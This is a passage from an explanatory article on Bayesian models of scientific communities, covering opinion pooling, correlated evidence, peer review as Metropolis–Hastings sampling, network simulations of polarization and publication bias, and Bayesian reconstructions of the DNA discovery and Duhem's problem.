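The opinions in the last row come from an example by the philosopher David Christensen, which Easwaran and colleagues discuss. A doctor is 97 percent sure that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. She asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently, and he arrives at the same dose with 96 percent confidence. If she averaged their confidence levels, she would become slightly less sure because a colleague had agreed with her, which seems absurd. Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when a person's updated opinion falls outside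 the range of everyone's original opinions, and they argue that a good rule has to allow this, which linear pooling never does.

Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling suits people who interpret the same information differently, while multiplicative pooling suits people whose information is private, apart from some common background. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, likewise describe multiplicative pooling as a way of adding another person's evidence to one's own.

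Dietrich and List think that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. Another drawback is that the result can depend on the order in which opinions are averaged. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, a person with a credence of 0.3 meets two colleagues, one at 0.5 and one at 0.8, and averages her current credence with each colleague's in turn. She ends at 0.6 if she meets the colleague at 0.5 first, and at 0.525 if she meets the colleague at 0.8 first.

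One advantage of averaging over geometric pooling is that the group's probability for a claim depends only on the members' probabilities for that claim. Suppose two researchers each give probability 0.5 to a virus as the cause of a disease. One gives a toxin 0.4 and a gene 0.1, and the other gives the toxin 0.1 and the gene 0.4. Geometric pooling puts the virus at 0.56 if the group lists all three causes, but at 0.5 if it combines the toxin and the gene as "not a virus", so whoever draws up the list can change the result.

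Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found that Bayes' theorem leads to a linear rule when a decision maker has specified only the average opinion she expects from each expert and wants her formula to meet a certain consistency condition. When she takes the experts to be conditionally independent, the result is a product formula instead.

A complete Bayesian would not need any of these rules. She would treat a colleague's opinion as evidence, and ask how likely the colleague would be to report 0.8 if the hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. Mulligan (2019), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, favors this approach because it can handle colleagues of differing ability who have influenced one another. But it takes a lot of work. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that a person with two colleagues who hold views on just two claims,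 in steps of 0.1, would need probabilities for more than 300,000 possibilities. Upco is a shortcut that gives the same result as the full calculation in a simple case, where the Bayesian thinks the chance of a colleague reporting *q* is proportional to *q* if the claim is true and to 1 − *q* if it is false.

### A community of Bayesians that isn't a Bayesian

When new evidence arrives, the average produced by linear pooling moves too little, as it did with the skeptic and the agnostic. If two scientists assign a hypothesis probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and both read a result with a Bayes factor of 4 in its favor, they update to 0.5 and 0.94. Their average rises from 0.5 to 0.72, while a single Bayesian who started at 0.5 would rise to 0.8.

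Geometric pooling with weights that add up to 1 avoids this, because it averages the logarithms of the odds, and a shared Bayes factor shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount. The group goes from 0.5 to 0.8, as it should. The cost appears when only one of the two has read the result:

| Who has read the result | Right answer | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scientists | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
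| Only the scientist at 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

When only one of two scientists has seen a result, geometric pooling gives it half its proper weight on the log scale. Multiplicative pooling handles that case correctly but counts a published result twice, once for each reader. Dietrich proved in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that no pooling rule can handle both private and published results correctly. An exception is possible for a group that assigns a probability to every possible piece of evidence as well as to every theory, but no real field does this.

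Geometric pooling also lets any member with positive weight veto a theory. If one of them assigns it probability zero, the group must too, and no later evidence can raise that probability. If every theory on the list is ruled out by at least one such member, the rule gives no answer. Dietrich shows that the only rules that cover such cases and update correctly on published results of every kind are those that let one member decide for everyone.

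Real fields contain both published results and private ones, such as failed experiments that nobody wrote up. So there is no way to summarize a field's opinions in one set of probabilities that will always update as a Bayesian's would. A field that keeps a record of its evidence, separate from its members' opinions, doesn't need such a summary.

### Teams that share their mistakes

Even a perfect record of the evidence is misleading if the teams' errors are connected. Two laboratories may use the same make of instrument, strain of mouse or statistical software, and their directors may have studied under the same professor. Dietrich and List note that the multiplicative rule is not justified in such cases, because the joint strength of two correlated pieces of evidence isn't the product of their separate strengths.

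A small model shows how much a shared fault can matter. Suppose a working instrument reads positive 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. Each instrument also has a 5 percent chance of a manufacturing fault that makes it read positive every time. The prior probability of the hypothesis is 0.2, and every team reports a positive reading. In one version, all the instruments come from a single batch, so either all of them have the fault or none do. In the other, each team builds its own instrument, and the faults occur independently.

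| Teams, all positive | Bayes factor, one batch | Posterior, one batch | Bayes factor, separate instruments | Posterior, separate instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.46 | 3.4 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.65 | 11.4 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 0.70 | 38 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.64 | 438 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.43 | 190,000 | 0.99998 |

If the teams use separate instruments, each new positive reading makes the case for the effect much stronger. If all the instruments come from a single batch, the case is strongest after three positive readings and then weakens, until ten support the effect less than one does. This happens because a working instrument would miss a true effect a fifth of the time, so ten positive readings in a row suggest that the batch is faulty. A negative reading from one of the ten teams would show that the whole batch works, since a faulty instrument never reads negative,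 and the Bayes factor would then be about 65,000.

The numbers are this extreme because the imaginary fault is so simple. If faulty instruments sometimes gave negative readings, a single dissenting result would be less decisive. But Dellsén makes a similar argument about expert opinion. He considers a hypothesis he calls Groupthink, according to which nearly all the remaining experts adopt the majority view once one forms, whatever the evidence. Groupthink would tend to produce unanimity, so a little dissent is evidence against it. Dellsén concludes that a 97 percent consensus on climate change is plausibly better evidence for a layperson than 100 percent agreement would be. He doesn't apply this to questions on which experts could hardly be wrong, such as whether the Earth is round.

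All this seems to support the old advice to seek evidence from different kinds of sources, and there is some evidence that claims from independent teams replicate better. Philosophers call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more. In their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that it has exceptions. In the simplest version of their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or useless, in which case it reads positive at random with probability *a*. A scientist gets two positive readings. The Bayes factors are

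$$\text{same instrument twice:}\quad 1+\frac{r}{(1-r)\,a^2}$$

$$\text{two separate instruments:}\quad \left(1+\frac{r}{(1-r)\,a}\right)^2$$

Suppose an instrument has a probability *r* = 0.2 of being reliable, and a useless instrument gives a positive reading with probability *a* = 0.1. Two positive readings from the same instrument then give a Bayes factor of 26, while one from each of two instruments gives only 12.25. A useless instrument would give two positives in a row only 1% of the time, so the second reading is strong evidence that the instrument works. In this model, repeating the same instrument gives stronger evidence exactly when the probability of a positive reading was below one half even if the hypothesis was true. If *r* is 0.8 instead, using two instruments gives a Bayes factor of 1,681, compared with 401 for using the same one twice.

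The philosopher François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often systematically biased rather than random. Suppose a useless instrument is stuck on one reading, and the chance that it is stuck on positive is 0.1. A second reading from the same instrument adds nothing, so the Bayes factor stays at 3.5, while readings from two separate instruments still give 12.25. Two separate instruments provide more confirmation than one instrument used twice for every value of *r* between 0 and 1. But Claveau also found that when independence comes in degrees, slightly more independence doesn't always give more confirmation.

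So the dispute depends largely on how instruments and methods fail. The failures that teams are likely to share, such as a contaminated reagent or a mistaken assumption from a standard textbook, mostly repeat themselves, so varied evidence protects against them better than repetition does. Repeating a measurement on the same instrument is still an easy way to rule out a fluke, and Bovens and Hartmann's result explains why it can be the better choice when nobody yet knows whether the instrument works.

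### Peer review as a sampling algorithm

So far, someone has had to know what every team found and do the arithmetic. In *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science*, Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues (2024) propose that a scientific community can combine its evidence without such a person. They extend to groups the theory of predictive coding, which holds that the brain works by reducing the errors in its predictions. In their model, each scientist makes private observations, forms a hypothesis to explain them, and then writes a paper presenting it. Other scientists accept or reject the paper based on their own hypotheses, and the accepted papers influence the next round of experiments.

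The mathematics comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw random samples from a probability distribution that is too hard to calculate directly. The algorithm starts from some current value, proposes a new one, and accepts it with a probability that ensures that, over many rounds, each value comes up as often as it should. Researchers had already built a language game on this idea. A speaker proposes a name for an object, and a listener decides whether to adopt it. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) gives the listener's probability of accepting as, in simplified notation,

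$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{P(z_L\mid w')}{P(z_L\mid w)}\right)$$

Here $w'$ is the proposed name, $w$ is the listener's current name, and $z_L$ is the listener's internal idea of the object. The speaker's evidence does not appear in the formula. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) shows that it cancels out of the ratio because the speaker draws her proposals from her own posterior, so her evidence already affects how often she proposes each name. The listener can therefore decide whether to accept a name without seeing her evidence. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extends the game to larger groups, where it approximates the right posterior, and tests it on synthetic data and images.

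For example, one of the two teams from the start of this section could be a journal's author and the other its reviewer. The author's posterior is 0.5, so half of her papers support the hypothesis and half oppose it. The reviewer has separate evidence that favors the hypothesis by a factor of 4. He approves any supporting paper when the field currently rejects the hypothesis, and approves an opposing paper a quarter of the time when the field currently accepts it. In the long run the field accepts the hypothesis 80 percent of the time, which is exactly the probability the two teams would have reached by combining their data.

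This result is elegant but requires some odd behavior. The author has to submit papers at random, in proportion to her degrees of belief, whereas most scientists would argue for the view they find more likely or more publishable. The reviewer has to compare the paper with the currently accepted view and then, in effect, make a random choice. Taniguchi and colleagues illustrate their model with a drug trial in which reviewers check the design, the statistics and the conclusions. Those checks are a fair description of peer review, but they don't calculate the acceptance ratio. The accepted view in the example would also keep changing forever, about once in every five submissions, without any new evidence.

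Authors can also send a rejected paper to another journal. If an author submits an opposing paper to up to four journals, each with a one-in-four chance of accepting it, the paper is published 68 percent of the time. The field then accepts the hypothesis 59 percent of the time instead of 80. With unlimited attempts, the figure falls to 50 percent, which is the author's own opinion, and the reviewers' evidence has no effect.

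Taniguchi and colleagues discuss several conditions. Every theory must have some chance of being proposed, because reviewing can't make up for theories that nobody can propose. The community mustn't get trapped in a cycle of theories, and its members should follow their own interests, because a few dominant groups or topics would slow down the search. They expect diversity to help with this. But scientists with very different internal models will reject most of each other's papers, which Taniguchi and colleagues raise as a worry about AI systems joining human researchers.

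If the reviewer's data differ a lot from the author's, he may reject good papers unfairly. If the data are public, the reviewer contributes only his own knowledge and way of interpreting them, so he has to leave the data themselves out of his verdict. If his factor of 4 came from the author's own experiment, accepting the paper would raise the field's probability to 0.8 when it should be 0.5, because the experiment would be counted twice.

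The model is most interesting as a version of the as-if reading. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that individual scientists could keep disagreeing, or even be wrong, while the distribution of accepted papers came close to the correct posterior. They also suggest that scientific revolutions correspond to the sudden jumps that some complex statistical models make as data accumulate. They don't claim that the process must lead to the truth.

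They also offer no data. The drug trial is an illustration, and they leave both simulations and empirical tests to future work. The nearest evidence comes from naming games with human players. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025), people accepted an AI partner's proposals more often when the formula gave a higher probability of acceptance. The fitted line had an average slope of about 0.65 and an intercept of about 0.2, whereas perfect agreement with the formula would have given a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. But these players were choosing names for things and had no careers or rival theories at stake. A journal could run a more relevant test by asking reviewers how well a submitted claim and the accepted view each fit what they already know, then checking whether its acceptance rates follow the ratio.

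## Simulated communities of Bayesian scientists

Philosophers of science have built computer models in which artificial scientists run experiments, share what they find and update by Bayes' theorem. The theorems about shared evidence assume that data keep arriving whatever anyone believes. In these simulations, scientists' opinions affect which experiments they run, whom they listen to or what gets published, so the evidence depends partly on what they believe. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) points out that a modeler decides what is true and can check whether the community finds it, while real scientists have to judge theories by whatever data they have collected.

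The agents are Bayesian only because someone programmed them that way, so a simulation can show what could happen in a community of Bayesians but not that actual scientists are Bayesian.

### Choosing between two treatments

The standard model comes from a 1998 paper by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied it to science in 2007. Researchers have an old treatment that they know works half the time, and a new one that works slightly more or slightly less often than that. Each round has four steps:

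1. Each researcher picks the treatment she thinks is better. She tries the new one only if she gives at least even odds that it is superior.
2. She uses it on *n* patients and counts the successes.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbors in a communication network.
4. She updates by Bayes' theorem.

If the new treatment's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, then *k* successes in *n* trials give a Bayes factor in its favor of

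$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2k-n}$$

The run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, whose probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. It is better, but only the last two researchers try it, and both get slightly discouraging results, each with a Bayes factor of 2/3. After everyone hears both results, the probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and because using the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, nobody discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would have stayed at 0.56 and run another trial.

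In simulations of up to about a dozen researchers, Zollman compared a cycle, where each researcher hears from only two neighbors, with a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. The cycle found the better treatment more often but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six researchers, density (the share of possible links that exist) predicted success better than any other common measure of network structure. Sparse networks succeed more often because a run of bad luck doesn't reach everyone at once, so a few researchers keep testing.

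All of these researchers update correctly. The failures happen because they stop collecting evidence, and they stop only if the old treatment is uninformative and nobody ever tests a treatment she thinks is probably worse. A researcher with a credence of 0.46 who cared about future patients might well try the new treatment again, since learning that it works would be worth a small expected loss now.

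Zollman (2010) found the same pattern in a version where researchers consider a range of possible success rates. Extreme initial opinions that were hard to shift also helped, because some researchers kept testing. But combining extreme opinions with limited communication was worse than either alone because the disagreement lasted too long, according to a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that measures to preserve a variety of approaches can delay agreement on a successful theory.

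### When less communication helps

Zollman's simulations used a new treatment that worked 50.1 percent of the time, which makes the problem very hard. The formula above shows how hard, for a researcher who treats 1,000 patients per round:

| Success rate of new treatment | Bayes factor from an average batch | Batches that point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 1.008 | 46% |
| 51% | 2.2 | 25% |
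| 52.5% | 150 | 5% |

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the cycle's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it was gone at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank in larger communities. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1 percent, the complete network was right 99.12 percent of the time and the cycle 100 percent. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977, a wait few people would accept for such a small gain in accuracy.

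Sparse communication helps only when researchers are few, samples are small and the theories are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding data, such as requiring more evidence before anyone abandons a theory, or having some researchers keep exploring both options. They say that these models match actual communities loosely at best, and that nobody knows which settings describe a real field.

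Modelers can take some settings from a real field. *An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) uses citation data from research on exosomes, tiny packets that cells release, though it models how researchers accumulate citations, not how they update their beliefs. It acknowledges that its conclusions still apply only to its artificial world. Modelers are also extending the standard model to new questions. *How the structure of scientific communities could impact the public uptake* applies it to citizens who learn about findings from scientists.

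Later research casts doubt on the best-known historical example of the effect. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method couldn't detect the relevant ones. In Zollman's account, this result spread so widely that researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the hypothesis. If they are right, the spread of his result can't have been the main cause. They add that other examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

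The laboratory evidence is a little better. *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (Angere and Olsson, 2017) describes a 2008 experiment in which volunteers searched for the highest-scoring number and could see their neighbors' scores. Fully connected groups were faster, but they tended to settle for a decent answer when it was easy to find and the best one was hard to find. However, the volunteers were solving a puzzle and could guess however they liked, so the experiment supports the effect of the network more than the Bayesian part of the model.

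### Passing on conclusions without the data

In the standard model, researchers share data, but in Laputa, a program that Angere and Olsson use, they share only conclusions. Each of 25 inquirers investigates whether some claim is true and occasionally tells others that it is true or that it is false. A listener treats each message as evidence, weighted by how reliable she thinks the speaker is. She also revises her trust in each speaker, so one who keeps telling her implausible things loses credibility.

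Communication turned out to be very harmful. Inquirers who didn't communicate gained, on average, about five times as much confidence in the truth as those who communicated fully. The main reason is double-counting. If a listener thinks a colleague is right two thirds of the time, hearing the colleague's opinion once doubles her odds that it is true. Hearing it five times multiplies them by 32, even if the colleague has learned nothing new. If most inquirers start out leaning slightly toward the wrong answer, they can persuade the rest by repeating it.

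Updating trust makes things worse, because an inquirer can lose faith in her own experiments. In one of Angere and Olsson's examples, she starts by giving the claim a probability of a little under 0.14, and her experiments give the right answer every time. If her initial trust in them is weak enough, she concludes that they are systematically wrong and becomes ever more certain of the falsehood.

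Angere and Olsson then let inquirers repeat a message only after a new experiment of their own had supported it. Under this rule, more communication sped up inquiry and never lowered the average gain. But it still tended to make majority opinion less accurate, because even honest messages make inquirers' errors less independent.

Angere and Olsson conclude that scientists should be slower to publish, which is a lot to infer from this model. Real papers contain data and citations, which help readers see when two papers rest on the same experiment. Angere and Olsson cite some experimental support for the way their inquirers adjust belief and trust, but they don't test how communication affects an actual field. The lesson about repetition is more convincing, because counting the same evidence twice is a mistake in any community.

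### Distrusting people who disagree

O’Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, return to the two-treatment model and let everyone see everyone's data. But their scientists trust a colleague's data less the more they disagree with her. Suppose Ian reports evidence E to Jill, and *d* is the difference between their probabilities that the new treatment is better. Jill's confidence that the evidence is real is

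$$P_f(E)=1-\min(1,\,d\,m)\,\bigl(1-P_i(E)\bigr)$$

Here $P_i(E)$ is the probability she gave to E before Ian reported it, and *m* sets how quickly her trust falls with disagreement. She then updates by Jeffrey's rule, an extension of Bayes' theorem to uncertain evidence, which averages what she would believe if E had happened and what she would believe if it hadn't:

$$P_f(H)=P_i(H\mid E)\,P_f(E)+P_i(H\mid \text{not }E)\,\bigl(1-P_f(E)\bigr)$$

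Suppose *m* is 2, Ian is at 0.6 and Jill is at 0.3. The new treatment works either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and Ian reports 7 successes in 10 trials. He moves to 0.88. Jill would have moved to 0.68 if she had trusted him completely, but she discounts his data and reaches only 0.45. Both have moved the right way, yet the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so she will trust his next result even less. Once the gap reaches 0.5, she ignores his data entirely. If she is also below 0.5, she never tests the new treatment, and only data from people closer to her own view can change her mind.

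Every simulated community reached a consensus without the discounting. When it was included, 50 percent of runs across all settings ended in polarization, 40 percent in a correct consensus and 10 percent in a wrong one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these shares too seriously, because they depend on which settings one includes. They also count a run as polarized if a single scientist holds out permanently, which most people wouldn't call polarization.

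The result depends on trust falling to zero. When *m* is 1 or less, everyone eventually agrees, although at *m* = 1 this takes two to three times as long as without discounting. In a harsher version, Jill thinks evidence is less likely to be real because Ian reported it. She then treats his good results as evidence against the treatment, which puts her and Ian on opposite sides of the mathematical condition for polarization, and more scientists end up believing the falsehood.

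The dispute over chronic Lyme disease motivated O'Connor and Weatherall's model. Some doctors believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and needs long treatment. Most doctors disagree, and controlled trials have found no benefit from long treatment. Each side distrusts the other's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall say their model shows how such a split could in principle arise even among honest researchers who want the same thing. They didn't measure how much either side discounts the other's data, so the case illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

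Telling scientists to trust everyone equally would be a poor solution. Tobacco companies once funded misleading research on smoking, and in another model that O'Connor and Weatherall discuss, communities did better when they could learn to ignore such a biased source. Under the discount rule, scientists judge a source by her opinions, but her track record would be a better guide. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence on Lyme disease, since both sides might trust people whose views are closer to their own.

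### Agreeing on the data but not on the Bayes factor

Like Ana and Ben with their lake, scientists who see the same data can split if they give it different Bayes factors. In a further variant of the model, everyone starts at 0.5 and sees every result. They agree that positive readings should occur, say, 60 percent of the time if the hypothesis is false. If it is true, the correct figure is 50 percent, but each scientist has her own estimate of it. After each experiment, each scientist averages her estimate with those of colleagues whose estimates and opinions about the hypothesis are close to hers.

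Suppose the hypothesis is true, one scientist has the correct figure of 50 percent and another believes it is 35 percent. Exactly half of the readings come out positive:

| Readings in the first experiment | Scientist with the correct figure | Scientist who expects 35% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

If scientists listen only to people whose opinions are within 0.3 of their own, these two can still talk after 10 readings. They then settle on 42.5 percent, which is close enough to the truth for both to interpret later evidence correctly. If they wait until after 100 readings, their opinions are too far apart for them to talk, and they stay polarized.

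In the simulations, when scientists were moderately tolerant of colleagues with different figures, bigger experiments often made a correct consensus less likely, because people became confident before they had sorted out their assumptions. This didn't happen when scientists were very tolerant, or when their figures were similar to begin with. In some settings, though, small experiments made a wrong consensus more common.

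Talking helps in this model largely because the average of everyone's initial estimates is likely to be close to the truth. If a whole field had learned the same wrong figure from a textbook, talking would not correct it. The model also uses no data from a real field. It does suggest that scientists should discuss what a result would mean before a large study reports.

### Rival theories held side by side

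In the models so far, each scientist's opinion is her confidence in a single claim. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) gives its agents two complete theories of combustion. The older theory is that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so a burned material should lose mass. The newer one is that burning takes up oxygen, so the material should gain mass. Each agent assigns a probability to each theory and estimates what she would observe if that theory were true.

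In one simulation, eight agents observe how much gas a burning material absorbs, and eight others observe its mass, which increases. When the agents tell each other only what each theory predicts, the gas observers favor phlogiston and the mass observers favor oxygen. When they also share how strongly they support each theory, both groups come to favor oxygen.

Sharing conclusions therefore helps here, although it was harmful in Laputa. One likely reason is that Laputa's agents count each message as new evidence. Hallgren and colleagues' agents instead combine everyone's support much as geometric pooling does, so hearing the same opinion again can't push anyone beyond the most confident member of the group. The gas observers also have a lot to gain from listening, because their colleagues can see the evidence that matters.

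In another simulation, all the agents see everything, and the material starts gaining mass after 80 rounds of losing it. Support for oxygen rises only after a delay, because the new evidence first has to outweigh the old. Meanwhile, individual agents go through a period of real uncertainty. Hallgren and colleagues compare this to a crisis in science. But they generated the observations by computer and simplified both theories, and their agents have the oxygen theory in mind from the start, while eighteenth-century chemists had to think of it first.

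### Results that never get published

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how publication bias affects everyone who reads the same journals. A community tests one claim repeatedly until readers are confident enough to accept or reject it. Tests of a false claim come out positive with probability α, and tests of a true claim come out negative with probability β. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. Readers know α and β and apply Bayes' theorem correctly to what they read, but they don't realize that some negative results go unpublished.

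Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.2. Each published positive then multiplies readers' odds by 16, and each published negative divides them by 4.75. If scientists run 1,000 tests of a false claim, they will get about 50 positive and 950 negative results. If journals publish only one negative in 20, readers see about 50 positives and 48 negatives. Since a positive counts for more than a negative, readers become more and more confident in the false claim.

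Nissen and colleagues' formula for the average movement of belief implies that this happens whenever ρ is below

$$\rho^{*}=\frac{\alpha\,\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}}$$

| False positive rate (α) | False negative rate (β) | Belief in a false claim tends to rise if journals publish fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 9% of negative results |
| 5% | 40% | 15% |
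| 25% | 20% | 29% |
| 25%, but readers think it is 5% | 20% | 59% |

Luck still matters near these thresholds, so avoiding false acceptance requires a somewhat higher rate. In the second case, Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim is likely to become an accepted fact unless journals publish at least 20 percent of negative results. The last row represents p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report one that worked, which raises the false positive rate above the stated one.

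Demanding stronger evidence doesn't solve the problem. When the average published result supports the wrong conclusion, waiting for more results only makes the error more certain. Readers' priors usually make little difference. Nearly all true claims, however, are accepted, because selective publication favors positive results.

The result depends on readers not knowing about the missing studies. In the first case, a reader who knew that journals published only 10 percent of negative results would multiply her odds by 2.8 for each positive result and divide them by 27 for each negative one. Her beliefs would still tend towards the truth. In practice, the publication rate is hard to know, because estimating it requires the studies she can't see.

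Registration of drug trials makes it possible to check how many negative results get published. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative studies as negative, or about 13 percent. That is just above the threshold in the first row of the table and below the one in the second. But journals published another five negative studies as positive. If a false claim went through the same process, with α at 0.05, journals would publish about two positive results for every negative one, easily enough to mislead the readers in the model. The analysis measured what was published, not what doctors came to believe, so it supports the model's main input more than its conclusion.

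Negative results may become easier to publish once people believe a claim, because such results are then surprising. When biologists first proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates, the first papers all reported strong effects, and negative findings appeared in growing numbers only later. Nissen and colleagues found that if the publication rate for negative results rises with belief in the claim, communities accept far fewer false claims in many settings, though they still accept some. A community might become fairly confident of a false claim before the evidence against it is published.

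## Historical cases and the problem of new hypotheses

Philosophers and historians have reconstructed past episodes in Bayesian terms to find out whether real scientists update as the simulated ones do. They estimate the scientists' initial beliefs and how well each theory fitted the evidence, then check whether these estimates imply the conclusion the scientists reached.

### Four models of DNA

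Between 1951 and 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick worked through three models of the structure of DNA, and the chemist Linus Pauling proposed another. A Bayesian reconstruction of the episode uses Watson's memoir and historians' accounts to score how well each model fitted each piece of evidence the scientists discussed. The scores serve as likelihoods and take one of five values, from 0.3 (strongly inconsistent with the model) to 0.7 (strongly consistent).

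The first model twisted three chains together. Watson and Crick had no rival in mind, so it starts at 0.5 and competes with an imaginary model that scores 0.5 on everything. Two things supported it weakly (0.6 each): X-ray photographs, and an analogy with a protein structure that Pauling had discovered. Three counted strongly against it (0.3 each): DNA contained far more water than the model allowed, some atoms sat too close together, and nobody had found the positive ions needed to hold the chains in place. The Bayes factor is (0.6/0.5)² × (0.3/0.5)³, or 0.31, and the model falls to 0.24. Each later model takes its prior from an earlier model's posterior and has an earlier model as its rival:

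| Model | Rival | Prior | Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick, three chains | Imaginary neutral model | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Pauling, three chains (as Watson and Crick saw it) | Watson and Crick, three chains | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Watson, two chains, each base paired with its own kind | Watson and Crick, three chains | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| Watson and Crick, the double helix | Watson, two chains | 0.32 | 69 | 0.97 |

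DNA carries genetic information in the order of four chemical units called bases. The double helix pairs adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine, and it fitted five pieces of evidence that Watson's earlier two-chain model did not. Each piece of evidence contributes a factor of 0.7/0.3, and the five factors multiply to about 69.

The priors are the weak part of this analysis. When the double helix is assessed, its only rival gets a prior of 0.68, although that rival had just finished at 0.32. Likewise, the three-chain model falls to 0.24 and then returns as a rival at 0.76. The Bayes factors don't depend on the priors, though, and a factor of 69 would outweigh most reasonable ones. The analysis also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but atomic distances and hydrogen bonds both depend on how the bases pair up. Counting them as one piece of evidence lowers the last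 posterior only to 0.93.

The choice of scale is more troubling. A scale from 0.1 to 0.9 would have put the three-chain model at 0.015, Watson's two-chain model at 0.035 and the double helix at 0.9995. The narrower scale was chosen because the wider one made the scientists look more certain than they had said they were. That is a sensible way to choose a scale, but the match between the posteriors and the scientists' confidence then can't also count as evidence that they reasoned like Bayesians.

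A single score can also change the result. From Pauling's own point of view, his model has a probability of 0.46, slightly below even odds, yet he called it promising and submitted it for publication. The low figure is due entirely to the score for the cramped atoms, which became a serious worry only in the days after he submitted the paper. Without that score, the model's probability is 0.59.

### Blaming the assumption instead of the theory

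Scientists usually need extra assumptions to get a prediction out of a theory. If the prediction fails, they can't tell by logic alone whether the theory or an assumption is wrong. Philosophers name this difficulty after the physicist Pierre Duhem. The philosopher Jon Dorling gave the best-known Bayesian treatment of it in 1979, using the observation that the moon was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers considered the result a great success. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers hardly doubted the theory and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

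Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reduces the calculation to two lines. Let *T* be Newton's theory and *H* the assumption. Let *r* be the share of the probability of Newton's rivals that belongs to theories able to explain the speeding-up without giving up *H*. Then

$$\text{posterior odds of }T=\frac{\text{prior odds of }T}{1+r\times\text{prior odds of }H}$$

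$$\text{posterior odds of }H=r\times P(\text{not }T)\times\text{prior odds of }H$$

This treats *T* and *H* as independent beforehand and supposes that, once astronomers drop *H*, Newton's theory and its rivals explain the moon's motion equally well. Dorling puts *r* at 2 percent because nearly all the serious rivals explained the moon's motion as poorly as Newton's theory did.

| *T* before | *H* before | *r* | *T* after | *H* after |
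|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 2% | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.13 | 0.78 |

In the third row, the assumption starts out much more probable than the theory, yet the result counts almost entirely against the assumption. In the fourth, every rival theory easily explains the result, so the result counts against the theory being tested. Dorling thinks this is usually the case in the social sciences. Marx said workers' living standards would fall, but they rose. Almost every rival theory had predicted the rise, so it counted heavily against Marx's theory.

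Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, compares reconstructions like this to homework problems in which the student knows the answer and has to find numbers that produce it. A scientist who swapped the probabilities of the theory and the assumption would blame Newton's theory instead. Dorling can partly answer this, because his conclusion holds under large changes in the priors. It does depend on the 2 percent figure, but a historian could check that claim about nineteenth-century theories of gravity.

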